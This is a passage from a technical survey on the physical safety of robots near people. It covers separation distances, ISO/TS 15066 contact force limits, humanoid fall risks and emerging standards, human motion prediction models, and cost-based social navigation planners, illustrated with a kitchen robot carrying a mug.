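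The robot can also slow down as someone approaches. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) assumes constant braking at a rate $a$ and rearranges the formula to give the highest speed at which the robot may approach a person at distance $S$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2+(aT_r)^2+2a(S-C)}-aT_r-v_h$$

Here $C$ stands for all the margins together. The robot in the example brakes at 3.33 metres per second squared, so it may travel at 1.0 metre per second when it is 1.09 metres away and at 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.69 metres away. It must have stopped by the time it is 0.36 metres away. As with the earlier constraint on handovers, the woman would have to reach for the mug.

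Better hardware shortens the protective distance. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for an arm that moves at 5 metres a second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in another 100. The calculation leaves out the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position, and it assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres. At constant deceleration, stopping from that speed in 100 milliseconds would take 25 centimetres, which would raise the protective distance to about 0.44 metres. Integrators need to measure the stopping distance of the actual robot with the load it will carry.

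### Limiting how hard the robot can hit

Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how much the contact can hurt. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a simple collision model, in which a robot of mass $m_R$ moving at speed $v$ hits a stationary body part of mass $m_H$, and the tissue between them acts as a spring of stiffness $k$.

The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that shared speed is

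$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v.$$

The two masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The model assumes that all of the difference goes into the spring:

$$\tfrac12 m_Rv^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\mu v^2, \qquad \mu=\frac{m_Rm_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass of the pair. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores energy $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal, with $F$ as the largest force the standard allows, gives the highest permitted speed:

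$$v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* reproduces the specification's values as 140 newtons, 25 newtons per millimetre and 40 kilograms. The 140 newtons apply to sustained contact. ISO/TS 15066 allows twice as much for a contact shorter than half a second, which gives 280 newtons. If the robot's effective mass is 12 kilograms, then

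$$\mu=\frac{12\times40}{12+40}\approx9.23\text{ kg}, \qquad v=\frac{280}{\sqrt{9.23\times25{,}000}}\approx0.58\text{ m/s}.$$

At that speed the chest compresses by about 11 millimetres and absorbs about 1.6 joules.

The effective mass is the part of the robot's mass that takes part in the collision. ISO/TS 15066 allows engineers to estimate it as the load plus half the mass of the moving parts, according to *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022). For an arm with 23 kilograms of moving parts holding a half-kilogram mug, the effective mass would be 12 kilograms. If the base is also rolling, the effective mass may be larger, which would lower the permitted speed. At 100 kilograms, the permitted speed would be 0.33 metres a second.

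A hand that cannot recoil needs a lower speed limit than the chest. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* uses a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand, with the same force limits as for the chest of 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 after that. If the woman's hand is flat on the table when the gripper comes down on it, $\mu$ equals the robot's full 12 kilograms, and the permitted speed is about 0.30 metres a second. The robot must also stop pressing, or reduce the force to 140 newtons, within half a second.

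The speed in the formula is the arm's speed relative to the person. If the cook steps back towards the arm at 0.5 metres a second, the arm may approach him at only 0.08 metres a second. If he walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 metres a second, the model predicts a force of about 770 newtons, far above the limit. Zanella and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask how a stationary robot can remain "safe" if someone runs into it.

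### How good are the contact limits?

The force and pressure limits come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, which Zanella and colleagues describe. Researchers used a standard procedure to measure the pressure at which pain begins at 29 places on the body in 100 healthy adults. Earlier recommendations from German accident-insurance bodies also contributed reference measurements and criteria for a low risk of minor injury.

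Pain usually begins before injury, so a limit based on it leaves some margin for a healthy adult. But both sources covered only slow, sustained contact. The doubled limits for short impacts rest on separate biomechanical evidence that tissue tolerates brief loads better. The 280 newtons in the chest example is therefore twice a measured threshold, and nobody in the Mainz study was struck with that force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept these contact methods unchanged.

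Engineers disagree about whether the resulting speed limits are too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls them "severely conservative". It objects that the model treats the collision as fully inelastic and uses half the arm's mass, which ignores how the effective mass changes with posture. It instead proposes a controller that limits the energy directly.

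Zanella and colleagues, by contrast, warn that ambiguities in the standards can lead engineers to assess the same risk differently and sometimes to underestimate it. A 2022 paper named after the specification, *ISO/TS 15066*, gives the example of a robot hitting a trapped body part but touching it only very briefly. The specification treats contact with a trapped body part as sustained, but contact this short also fits its description of an impact. The paper sets out four possible interpretations.

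Both criticisms are plausible, because a model with two masses and one spring can overestimate the force in one collision and underestimate it in another. The formula is useful for choosing a speed during design, but it is safer to check that speed by having the robot hit a device that measures force and pressure.

### What the limits leave out

Neither formula includes temperature, so neither guards against scalding tea. The standard partly covers sharp objects, since it limits pressure as well as force. Force equals pressure times area, so an edge that touches one square millimetre is allowed only a hundredth of the force allowed over a square centimetre. But pain thresholds for pressure are a poor guide to the danger of a knife, which can cut as it slides. For hot or sharp objects, the risk assessment has to lead to other safeguards, such as a lid for the mug or a rule against carrying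 bare blades near people.

The limits also do little to prevent fear. The chest calculation would let the gripper approach the woman at 58 centimetres a second until contact, while the constraint for a calm handover in the previous section allowed only 10 centimetres a second at a distance of 20 centimetres.

ISO 10218 does not apply to the kitchen robot. Part 2 excludes household consumer products and service robots to which the public has access (ISO, 2025). The standard also does not cover hazards that arise because a mobile platform moves the arm, or hazards that arise when members of the public or non-working adults have access. A manufacturer can use the formulas for a home robot but cannot claim that the standard establishes safe values for the people who live in the home.

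The clearest gap in the data is on children, since the Mainz volunteers were all adults and a child's head may be at the height of an adult's chest. *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) argues that data from industrial arms cannot simply be extended to mobile robots in public. Most injury data came from robots with masses of up to 24 kilograms moving at 2 to 18 metres a second, whereas mobile robots weigh 20 to 250 kilograms, move at up to about 2 metres a second and mainly hit people's legs.

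Salvini and colleagues review mixed evidence on heavier robots. One set of experiments with robot arms suggested that robots over 16 kilograms should slow almost to a standstill near people. In other tests, mobile robots of 80 to 200 kilograms struck dummies representing children aged six and ten, at 0.55 and 1.66 metres a second, and the researchers calculated a low probability of even minor injury. The dummy tests do not establish what happens when a wheel rolls over a foot, or when the person is frail. Salvini and colleagues call for injury criteria that fit each kind of robot and its use.

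### Why switching off a humanoid can be dangerous

When a conventional factory arm loses power, its brakes normally lock the joints and hold it in place. Engineers can therefore rely on cutting the power as a last resort. A humanoid that balances on two legs needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall on someone nearby. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls this problem the "fail-passive gap".

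Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules, more than 600 times the energy permitted in the chest example. Only part of that energy would reach a person underneath, but even a small part would far exceed the limit.

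A humanoid can use a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt, but safety then depends on the software that keeps the robot balanced. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* examines a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone crosses it. The stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The humanoid can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. The study therefore bases its separation distance on the longest stopping time measured and restricts where and how fast the robot may walk. It does not claim that the distance is certified or that the complete humanoid meets a performance level, although it selects components capable of level e.

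A robot can hurt someone while trying not to fall. Salvini and colleagues imagine a humanoid in a crowded airport that loses its balance when a passenger bumps into it. It throws its arms forward to recover and hits a passer-by.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the safety design of its robot Digit changed. By the third generation, Digit's only safety function was a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but Digit would fall if communication with the controller failed. The company next added a category 1 stop and an onboard safety controller that can intervene when the main software makes an error. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that this onboard controller provides safety functions at performance level d. Agility still judged these measures insufficient to protect people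 nearby, so it put every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

Agility designed Digit 5 to work without barriers at a safe distance from people, an approach it calls "cooperative safety". An onboard Nvidia computer runs the functions that detect people, and Agility says the robot responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted by Tangermann, 2026, in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Sitting makes the robot lower and more stable, so it has less far to fall if it loses power. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves, according to *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026).

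Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Because the earlier models worked behind barriers, those hours are weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 will be without barriers. Agility's own account gives neither a stopping distance nor a rate of missed detections, which an outsider would need to work out how close a person can safely stand. Claims Journal also notes that humanoids with legs are less predictable and pose a greater risk near people than similar robots on wheels, which is a good reason to give the kitchen robot wheels.

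### Rules for homes, humanoids and learned safety functions

The standard closest to the mug errand is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, which travel around and handle objects for people, as well as robots that physically assist or carry them. Manufacturers following it assess risks much as they would for industrial robots, but ISO left fuller numerical data on children, elderly people and pregnant women to future editions. A later draft revision widens the scope to service robots in general. For now, manufacturers of home robots have no table of contact limits that covers everyone in an ordinary family.

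Humanoids do not yet have a finished safety standard of their own. Agility says it is helping to write ISO 25785-1, which is for "dynamically stable" industrial mobile robots (those that must actively balance), and a related American technical report. Because ISO 25785-1 covers industrial robots, humanoids in homes would still lack a dedicated standard after it is finished.

In August 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft guideline for a national system of humanoid standards, and took comments until 23 September. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the system would include at least 100 key standards by 2028, on subjects including testing, safety governance and ethics. The guideline is a plan for writing standards, and itself sets no limit on how hard a humanoid may hit someone. Sárosi's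 (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

The EU recognised the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, IBF Solutions reports. A robot that complies with the standard is therefore legally presumed to meet the Directive's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Directive from 20 January 2027. It also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress that sharing a space with a machine can cause, which the formulas for distance and force do not account for.

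Under the Regulation, if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer cannot certify it alone and must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. This rule would clearly cover a person detector that kept learning in the customer's kitchen and decided when the arm had to stop. The wording is less clear about a neural network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The rule would not cover a learned policy that only chooses how to carry the mug if a separate, conventional safety function limited its motion.

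An outside assessor still needs a way to judge a learned detector. Agility is contributing to a technical specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and wants it to require measured performance, detection of AI failures and monitoring after deployment. Monitoring matters because a detector can perform well in the factory's tests but miss people in situations its developers did not anticipate, such as when steam half hides a cook or a child crawls under the table.

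## Predicting what people will do

The protective distance in the previous section is based on the worst-case prediction that the cook will walk straight at the arm. He will rarely do this, so the prediction is little help in choosing a route. To get past him, the robot also needs to know where he will probably be. It gets this forecast from its human model, which engineers can replace without changing the rest of the controller.

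### Standing still or walking straight on

The simplest model is that people stay where they are. The robot plans a path around the cook's current position and replans if he moves. This works while he stands stirring a sauce. But when he walks across the robot's path, the robot keeps heading for the space in front of him, which he is about to enter, and has to swerve each time it replans.

A constant-velocity model assumes that he will carry on as he is going. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, define it using only the last two measured positions. If $\Delta$ is the displacement between them, the predicted position $k$ steps ahead is

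$$\hat p_{t+k} = p_t + k\Delta.$$

The robot can now aim for the space behind him. But any error in $\Delta$ is added to the forecast at every step. If the measurements are 0.4 seconds apart and $\Delta$ is wrong by 5 centimetres, the forecast for 4.8 seconds ahead, which takes 12 steps, is wrong by 60 centimetres.

The model also cannot foresee a turn or a stop. In one scene that Schöller and colleagues show, its worst prediction was for a pedestrian who made a sudden, sharp turn. People in kitchens often turn and stop. If a cook walks at a metre a second to a sink one metre away, a three-second forecast puts him two metres past the sink, on the other side of the wall. Engineers still use the model because it takes little computation and needs no training. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) uses it for people walking in a straight line and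 a separate formula for people moving in circles.

### Everywhere a person could get to

The robot can compute a reachable set, which contains every position the cook could occupy within a given time, instead of guessing one path. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual assumption, taken from ISO 13855, that any part of the body can move at up to 2.0 metres a second in any direction. If the robot's motion stays outside the set, it cannot hit him, provided the sensors locate him correctly and he moves no faster than assumed.

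The reachable set grows quickly. It extends 0.8 metres from each part of the person's body in the 0.4 seconds that the robot in the previous section needs to react and stop. In three seconds it extends six metres, which covers most kitchens. Engineers therefore tend to use reachable sets to check that the robot can stop in time, as Thumm and colleagues do, and use another model to choose the route.

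Even over 0.4 seconds the set is larger than it needs to be, since a hand that is reaching forward cannot instantly fly backwards. Thumm and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the positions of 13 joints, along with its own likely error for each. They then corrected those error estimates by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works as follows:

1. Run the network on recordings it has not trained on, and divide each actual error by the error the network estimated.
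2. Find the ratio that 99.99% of the results do not exceed.
3. For each new prediction, multiply the estimated error by that ratio, and draw a sphere of that radius around the predicted joint.

The resulting sets had a median volume of 0.090 cubic metres, compared with 0.686 for the sets based on a speed of 2.0 metres a second. The spheres were meant to contain the joints 99.99% of the time. The correction reduced the share of cases in which joints fell outside them from 0.68% to 0.016%, still slightly above the intended 0.01%.

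The method's guarantee holds only if new movements resemble those used for the correction, which came from half of one person's recordings. The test recordings came from one other person, and Thumm and colleagues removed any movement faster than 2.0 metres a second, so the results do not cover someone who flings out an arm in alarm. They estimate fewer than 9.5 dangerous failures in 10 million hours, just inside the limit for performance level d. But that figure assumes a person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour, which a cook in a small kitchen could easily exceed. They add that level d also requires safeguards such as fault-tolerant hardware.

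### The freezing robot problem

A robot that plans its whole route around cautious forecasts of people's movements may fail to find a safe route. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Many planners attach a region of uncertainty to each person's predicted position, and this region grows the further ahead they predict. When several people are nearby, the regions merge until they cover all the free space. Every path then appears to carry too high a risk of collision, so the robot stops or takes a long detour, even though a usable path typically exists.

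One response is to avoid places where this is likely to happen. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel et al., 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, marks the zone where the robot could freeze or obstruct people, and steers round it. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. However, this only works if there is room to go round, and a galley kitchen may have none. Another response is to narrow the forecasts using what the robot knows about where people are going.

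### Heading for a goal, more or less

People usually walk somewhere for a reason, and a kitchen has only a few likely destinations. The noisily rational model assumes that a person tends to choose actions that serve their goal but sometimes chooses others. The probability of action $u$ in state $x$ is

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u')}},$$

where $Q$ measures how well an action serves the goal. When $\beta$ is zero, all actions are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows, the person almost always takes the best one. With a high $\beta$, the robot expects the cook to walk directly to the sink and plans a path close beside his. This fails if he is really going to the fridge, or steps round a spill that the robot has not detected.

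*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats $\beta$ as a measure of how much the robot should trust its model of the person, and the robot updates $\beta$ as the person moves. The cook may be acting for a good reason that the model leaves out, so a low $\beta$ does not necessarily mean that he is irrational.

In their running example, $Q$ is minus the total distance the person would walk, counting the step itself and the remaining distance to the goal. Suppose the cook is $D$ metres from the sink and can take a half-metre step towards it or away from it. The first choice gives a total of $D$ metres and the second $D+1$, so the two values of $Q$ differ by 1. Suppose also that the robot considers only two values of $\beta$, 3 and 0.3, and starts by giving them equal probability. The cook then steps away from the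 sink:

| | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of a step away, $1/(1+e^{\beta})$ | 0.047 | 0.426 |
| Product of the two | 0.024 | 0.213 |
| **Probability after the step** | **0.10** | **0.90** |

The last row applies Bayes' rule by dividing each product by the sum of the products. One unexpected step has raised the probability of the lower $\beta$ from 0.50 to 0.90. The robot now puts the chance that his next step will also be away from the sink at 39%, up from 24%, so its forecast spreads out and it gives him more room. Confidence returns more slowly, as he would have to take five steps towards the sink before the higher $\beta$ became more probable again.

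Fisac and colleagues tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, using about ten candidate values of $\beta$. A simulated drone flew past each recorded person, using either the updated $\beta$ or a fixed value of 0.05 or 10. When people walked round a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model, the drone with the updated $\beta$ stayed further from them and reached its goal sooner. When they headed for an unknown destination, that drone was several seconds faster and came no closer to them. When they walked to the expected goal, the three versions performed similarly.

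The recorded people could not react to the drone, and the model assumes that they would not. The planner accepted a collision probability of up to 1%, which it approximated from the riskiest moment of each path. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is optimistic, though they expect frequent replanning to compensate. In a kitchen where people run errands that the robot cannot anticipate, $\beta$ might stay low much of the time, and the wide forecasts could make the robot freeze again.

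*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) combines this model with reachable sets. The robot computes where a person could go using only actions whose probability under the model is above some threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a robot certain that $\beta$ is 3 would exclude the cook's step away from the sink, while one certain that $\beta$ is 0.3 would include it. The resulting set is smaller than the full reachable set, but it no longer protects the cook if he takes an action below the threshold.

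### Making room for each other

Better forecasts of each person's movements cannot completely solve the freezing problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, considers a robot that knows everyone's future path exactly. If those paths are fixed, each additional person can only take away free space, so the robot's best path gets worse as the crowd grows. Two people walking side by side can block a corridor. They would probably move apart to let someone through, but a robot that treats their paths as fixed cannot plan on this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes freezing to both excessive uncertainty and the lack of a model of cooperation.

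Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's and the people's paths together. The method begins with a separate forecast for each of them, then multiplies the probability of every combination of paths by a factor for each pair at each moment:

$$1-\alpha\, e^{-d^2/2h^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two bodies, $h$ sets how much room they leave and $\alpha$ sets how strongly they avoid each other. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the bodies coincide, 0.40 at a distance of $h$ and 0.99 at $3h$. Combinations in which someone makes room therefore become more probable than collisions, and the robot follows its part of the most probable combination. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because a robot that acted on it would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

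Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea over 488 runs in a busy university cafeteria. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator had to stop the robot because it was within a metre of someone and neither was avoiding a collision. A planner without cooperation was unsafe in 63% of its runs, and the full cooperative planner in 19%. The planner without cooperation kept trying to move along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough. A third planner, which only moved straight ahead and slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre.

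This is strong evidence for modelling cooperation in crowds, although the operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced how people behaved. Modelling cooperation can be dangerous if the robot relies on someone who has not noticed it. Trautman argues that if a person does not yield as the robot approaches, new measurements will outweigh the robot's prediction of cooperation and it will go round the person. The robot can only do this if it still has enough time and space.

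The robot could also check earlier whether the person will cooperate. In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021) have the robot give a warning when a collision is likely, then infer from the person's response whether they are aware of the danger and willing to help avoid it. They tested this only in simulation, with a self-driving car flashing its headlights at a pedestrian. A kitchen robot could beep instead, but a cook might soon find the beeping annoying.

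### Networks trained on recorded crowds

A learned predictor's assumptions come from data. Researchers train a neural network on recordings of people walking, and the network then uses the last few seconds of movement to predict likely paths. In principle, it can learn how people turn, form groups and avoid each other without anyone writing rules for these behaviors.

The usual score for such predictions is the average displacement error, the mean distance between predicted and actual positions:

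$$\text{ADE}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

Schöller and colleagues compared predictors on 1,950 pedestrians filmed in five scenes. Each predictor was given 3.2 seconds of movement and forecast the next 4.8, and the researchers tested each trained model on a scene left out of its training. The constant-velocity model had an average error of 0.39 metres, while two leading networks of the time had errors of 0.44 and 0.45. Another network, Social GAN, makes 20 guesses, and the researchers scored only the best one. Its error was 0.32 metres, compared with 0.28 for a constant-velocity model that also made 20 guesses in randomly varied directions. Social GAN did better in three of the five scenes, however.

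The networks did poorly partly because they had learned the layout of the training scenes. In four of the five scenes, most people walked across the image, but in the fifth, outside a hotel, most walked up or down it. A standard recurrent network tested on the hotel scene had an error of 2.91 metres, compared with 0.27 metres for a constant-velocity model. A network trained on street scenes could make similar mistakes in a kitchen.

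These were the networks available in 2019, and later ones may be more accurate. But greater accuracy does not necessarily make a robot behave better. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested Social GAN in the controller of a real robot moving among people in a laboratory. Its accuracy on recorded data held up in the laboratory, but the robot was no safer or more efficient than when the controller predicted that people would move at constant velocity.

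### Five predictors in one small workspace

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) studied this question with 80 participants, half at the University of Michigan and half at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse. Two people at a time built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a 3.5 by 3.5 metre workspace, while a robot drove between the tables. The tasks made the participants and the robot cross paths repeatedly. Michigan used a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and Toulouse used a bulky 227-kilogram one.

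The researchers changed only the predictor and kept the controller and its costs the same, including a cost for entering people's personal space. Each pair of participants worked with all five versions of the robot. The first ignored people, the second predicted that they would stand still, and the third predicted that they would keep a constant velocity. The fourth used forecasts from a network called Human Scene Transformer. The fifth used CoHAN, which predicts that people will cooperate and computes paths for them and the robot together, much as Khambhaita and Alami's corridor planner does.

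| Predictor | Average error in Michigan | Average error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Human Scene Transformer | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Constant-velocity prediction was the most accurate at both sites, but its errors were more than twice those in Schöller and colleagues' recordings for forecasts of the same length, probably because people working between tables often stop and turn.

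Participants and the human–robot team both reached fewer goals per second when prediction error was lower. People moved more smoothly, but their ratings of workload and discomfort were not significantly related to the error. Differences between people may partly explain the lower goal rate, since someone who works slowly is easier to predict and also gets less done. Even so, the results give no reason to choose a predictor for its displacement error alone.

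Stratton and colleagues point out that forecasts with the same displacement error can have very different consequences. If a forecast is half a metre behind the cook, the robot may conclude that it has time to cross in front of him and then block his way. If it is half a metre ahead, the robot may wait or pass behind him.

CoHAN, the cooperative predictor, also gave disappointing results. Participants took less direct paths around the robot with CoHAN than with any other version, and felt more discomfort than with the constant-velocity or standing-still versions. To find out why, the researchers scored how much each side's movements helped to avoid an approaching collision. A positive score means moving out of the way, and a negative score means moving further into it. The robot averaged 0.03 in Michigan and 0.18 in Toulouse, while people averaged −0.04 and 0.02. People therefore took less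 responsibility than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan they made collisions slightly more likely on average. There, they often ignored the small robot and reached round it. CoHAN assumes that both sides share the effort equally, so this behaviour made its forecasts less reliable.

People moved more smoothly around the robot that used Human Scene Transformer than around the robots that assumed people would keep a constant velocity or stand still, and it received the most positive comments. The robot that ignored everyone reached its goals fastest and had higher team productivity than the robots that used CoHAN or Human Scene Transformer. People also moved most smoothly around it, perhaps because, as one comment put it, the robot "seemed more predictable", but they reported more discomfort with it than with the robot that used Human Scene Transformer.

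When the robot moved more efficiently, people often moved less efficiently or felt less comfortable. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, people took less direct paths when the robot moved faster, and their discomfort rose when it moved faster and more directly. These are correlations, but one would expect them in a space where a person and a robot can't use the same gap at once.

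The robot never exceeded 0.3 metres a second, so it could travel less than 1.5 metres within its 4.8-second forecast, and people could easily walk round it. Prediction may matter more at higher speeds, when people have less time to correct the robot's mistakes. A motion-capture system also gave the robot people's exact positions, which no home robot has. The participants were all under 40 and had above-average experience of robots. CoHAN updated its plan only 8 times a second, compared with 50 for constant velocity, though pilot tests suggested that this was fast enough. The two sites differed in their participants as well as their robots, so the lower cooperation in Michigan may not have been because the robot was smaller.

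### Matching the model to the place

Predicting that people will keep walking at a constant velocity is a sensible default for corridors and shop floors, where they walk several metres without turning. A more complicated predictor should replace it only if it performs better on the robot itself, on measures such as blocked paths and discomfort as well as displacement error. When someone is sitting at a table, the robot can plan its base's route as if they will stay put, but its arm also has to allow for their hands moving.

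The noisily rational model is more useful where people move between a few known places, as in a kitchen. It can predict that the cook will stop at the sink, and updating $\beta$ lets the robot detect when he is doing something else. In dense crowds, the cafeteria results favour a cooperative model, but the model should have the robot do most of the yielding and should not assume that people have noticed the robot. A learned predictor is most promising where developers have recordings of similar people in a similar space, preferably with a robot among them.

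Reachable sets serve as a safety check on the robot's route past the cook. All the other models will sometimes be wrong about him, so however the robot chooses its route, it should still be able to stop before it reaches anywhere he could be by then.

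## Writing consideration for people into a planner by hand

Even a perfect forecast of the cook's path doesn't determine how the robot should behave around him. The robot could avoid hitting him either by passing just behind his back or by taking the long way round the table. A classical planner chooses between such routes by comparing their numerical costs, so an engineer who wants the robot to be considerate has to build consideration into those costs.

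### Costs on a map of the room

Sisbot, Alami and colleagues (2005), in *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, described an early planner of this kind, which they developed further in *A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (2007). The planner lays a grid over the floor and gives each cell a cost under three criteria:

- **Safety:** the cost is highest where the person is and falls with distance. It reaches zero about two metres from someone standing and three metres from someone sitting, on the reasoning that a seated person cannot easily move away and so tolerates less closeness.
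- **Visibility:** cells in front of the person cost little, cells they would have to turn their head to see cost more, and cells behind them cost the most. The effect fades after three or four metres, and the costs change when the person turns their head.
- **Hidden zones:** a cell behind an obstacle costs more the closer it is to the person, because a robot that suddenly emerges from behind a fridge at close range can frighten them. This effect ends at about three metres.

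One way to merge the costs is a weighted sum, such as $w_1c_{\text{safety}}+w_2c_{\text{visibility}}$. The hidden-zone cost covers places the person cannot see. The planner then searches for the path with the lowest total cost.

The weights act as exchange rates between the robot's time and the person's comfort. Suppose the direct route to the table is 4 metres long and passes 0.5 metres behind the cook, while the route round the table is 6 metres long and stays at least 1.5 metres from him. Let each metre of travel cost 1 point, plus $w$ times a closeness cost of $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the cook in metres and $\sigma$ is 0.7 metres. The closeness cost is then almost zero at two metres. If both routes pass him in a straight line, the totals are:

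| | Behind the cook | Round the table |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Closeness, added up along the route | 1.36 | 0.18 |
| Total if $w=1$ | **5.36** | 6.18 |
| Total if $w=3$ | 8.08 | **6.53** |

The robot switches to the longer route when $w$ passes about 1.7, but that number isn't based on anything about the cook, so an engineer has to try different values and see how people react. A weight that suits a cook chopping parsley may be too low when he is lifting a pan of boiling water.

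### Where the distances come from

Many engineers set the width of the closeness cost using the distances between people that Hall described in his work on personal space, or proxemics. They draw his zones as rings around each person, with the cost rising from the outer ring to the inner one. Sisbot and colleagues use 1 to 3 metres as the range for interactions between people who are not friends, and treat anything beyond 3 metres as public space. They add that the right distance depends on the person, since an elderly person might feel safe only at 4 metres, while a curious teenager might let the robot come very close.

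Their own trial shows that designers can misjudge a preference. At a convention, 38 volunteers each sat in an armchair while a robot brought them a television remote control from the front, the left or the right. The researchers expected people to prefer the front, where they could see the robot all the time. But 60% preferred the right, 24% the left and 16% the front, and 80% liked the front least. Some volunteers had stretched out their legs, so the robot stopped at their feet, too far away for them to reach the remote control comfortably.

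In the study of seated handovers that Kruse and colleagues review, people instead preferred a frontal approach to a diagonal one. Each result may be right for the chair, robot and object used in that study. But the visibility cost is lowest in front of a person, so a planner that weights it heavily would tend to choose the frontal approach, which most volunteers in the other study disliked.

### Treating people as forces

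The social force model avoids searching a map. Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár proposed it in 1995 to simulate pedestrians, as if each were a particle that its destination attracts and that other people and walls repel. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, use it to steer a 25-kilogram wheeled robot, on the assumption that people feel more comfortable around a robot that moves like a pedestrian. The total force on the robot is

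$$\vec F = m\,\frac{\vec v_{\text{des}}-\vec v}{\tau} + \sum_j \alpha e^{-d_j/\beta}\,\gamma(\phi_j)\,\vec e_j + \sum_k \alpha_b e^{-d_k/\beta_b}\,\vec e_k .$$

The first term pulls the robot of mass $m$ from its present velocity $\vec v$ towards its desired velocity $\vec v_{\text{des}}$, and a smaller $\tau$ makes it pull harder. The second term pushes the robot away from each person $j$ at distance $d_j$, and the third pushes it away from each wall $k$. The arrows $\vec e_j$ and $\vec e_k$ give the directions of the pushes. The factor

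$$\gamma(\phi)=\lambda+(1-\lambda)\frac{1+\cos\phi}{2}$$

weakens the push from people who are not in the robot's way. It is 1 when the robot and the person meet head-on and falls to $\lambda$, here 0.04, when they are moving directly apart. The forces exist only in software, which calculates how the robot would move if they were real and sends the resulting speeds to the wheels.

After calibrating the model in simulation, Jafari and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 125 newtons and $\beta$ to 1.9 metres. A person straight ahead therefore pushes the robot back with 26 newtons at three metres and 74 newtons at one metre. The desired speed is 2.5 metres a second in free space and falls as the total push increases. These values imply that a robot driving straight at a motionless person in open space would stop about 40 centimetres away, where push and pull cancel. It would stay there, blocking the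 person's way, because neither force has a sideways component. A small sidestep by the person would break the deadlock.

### Showing which mug the robot will take

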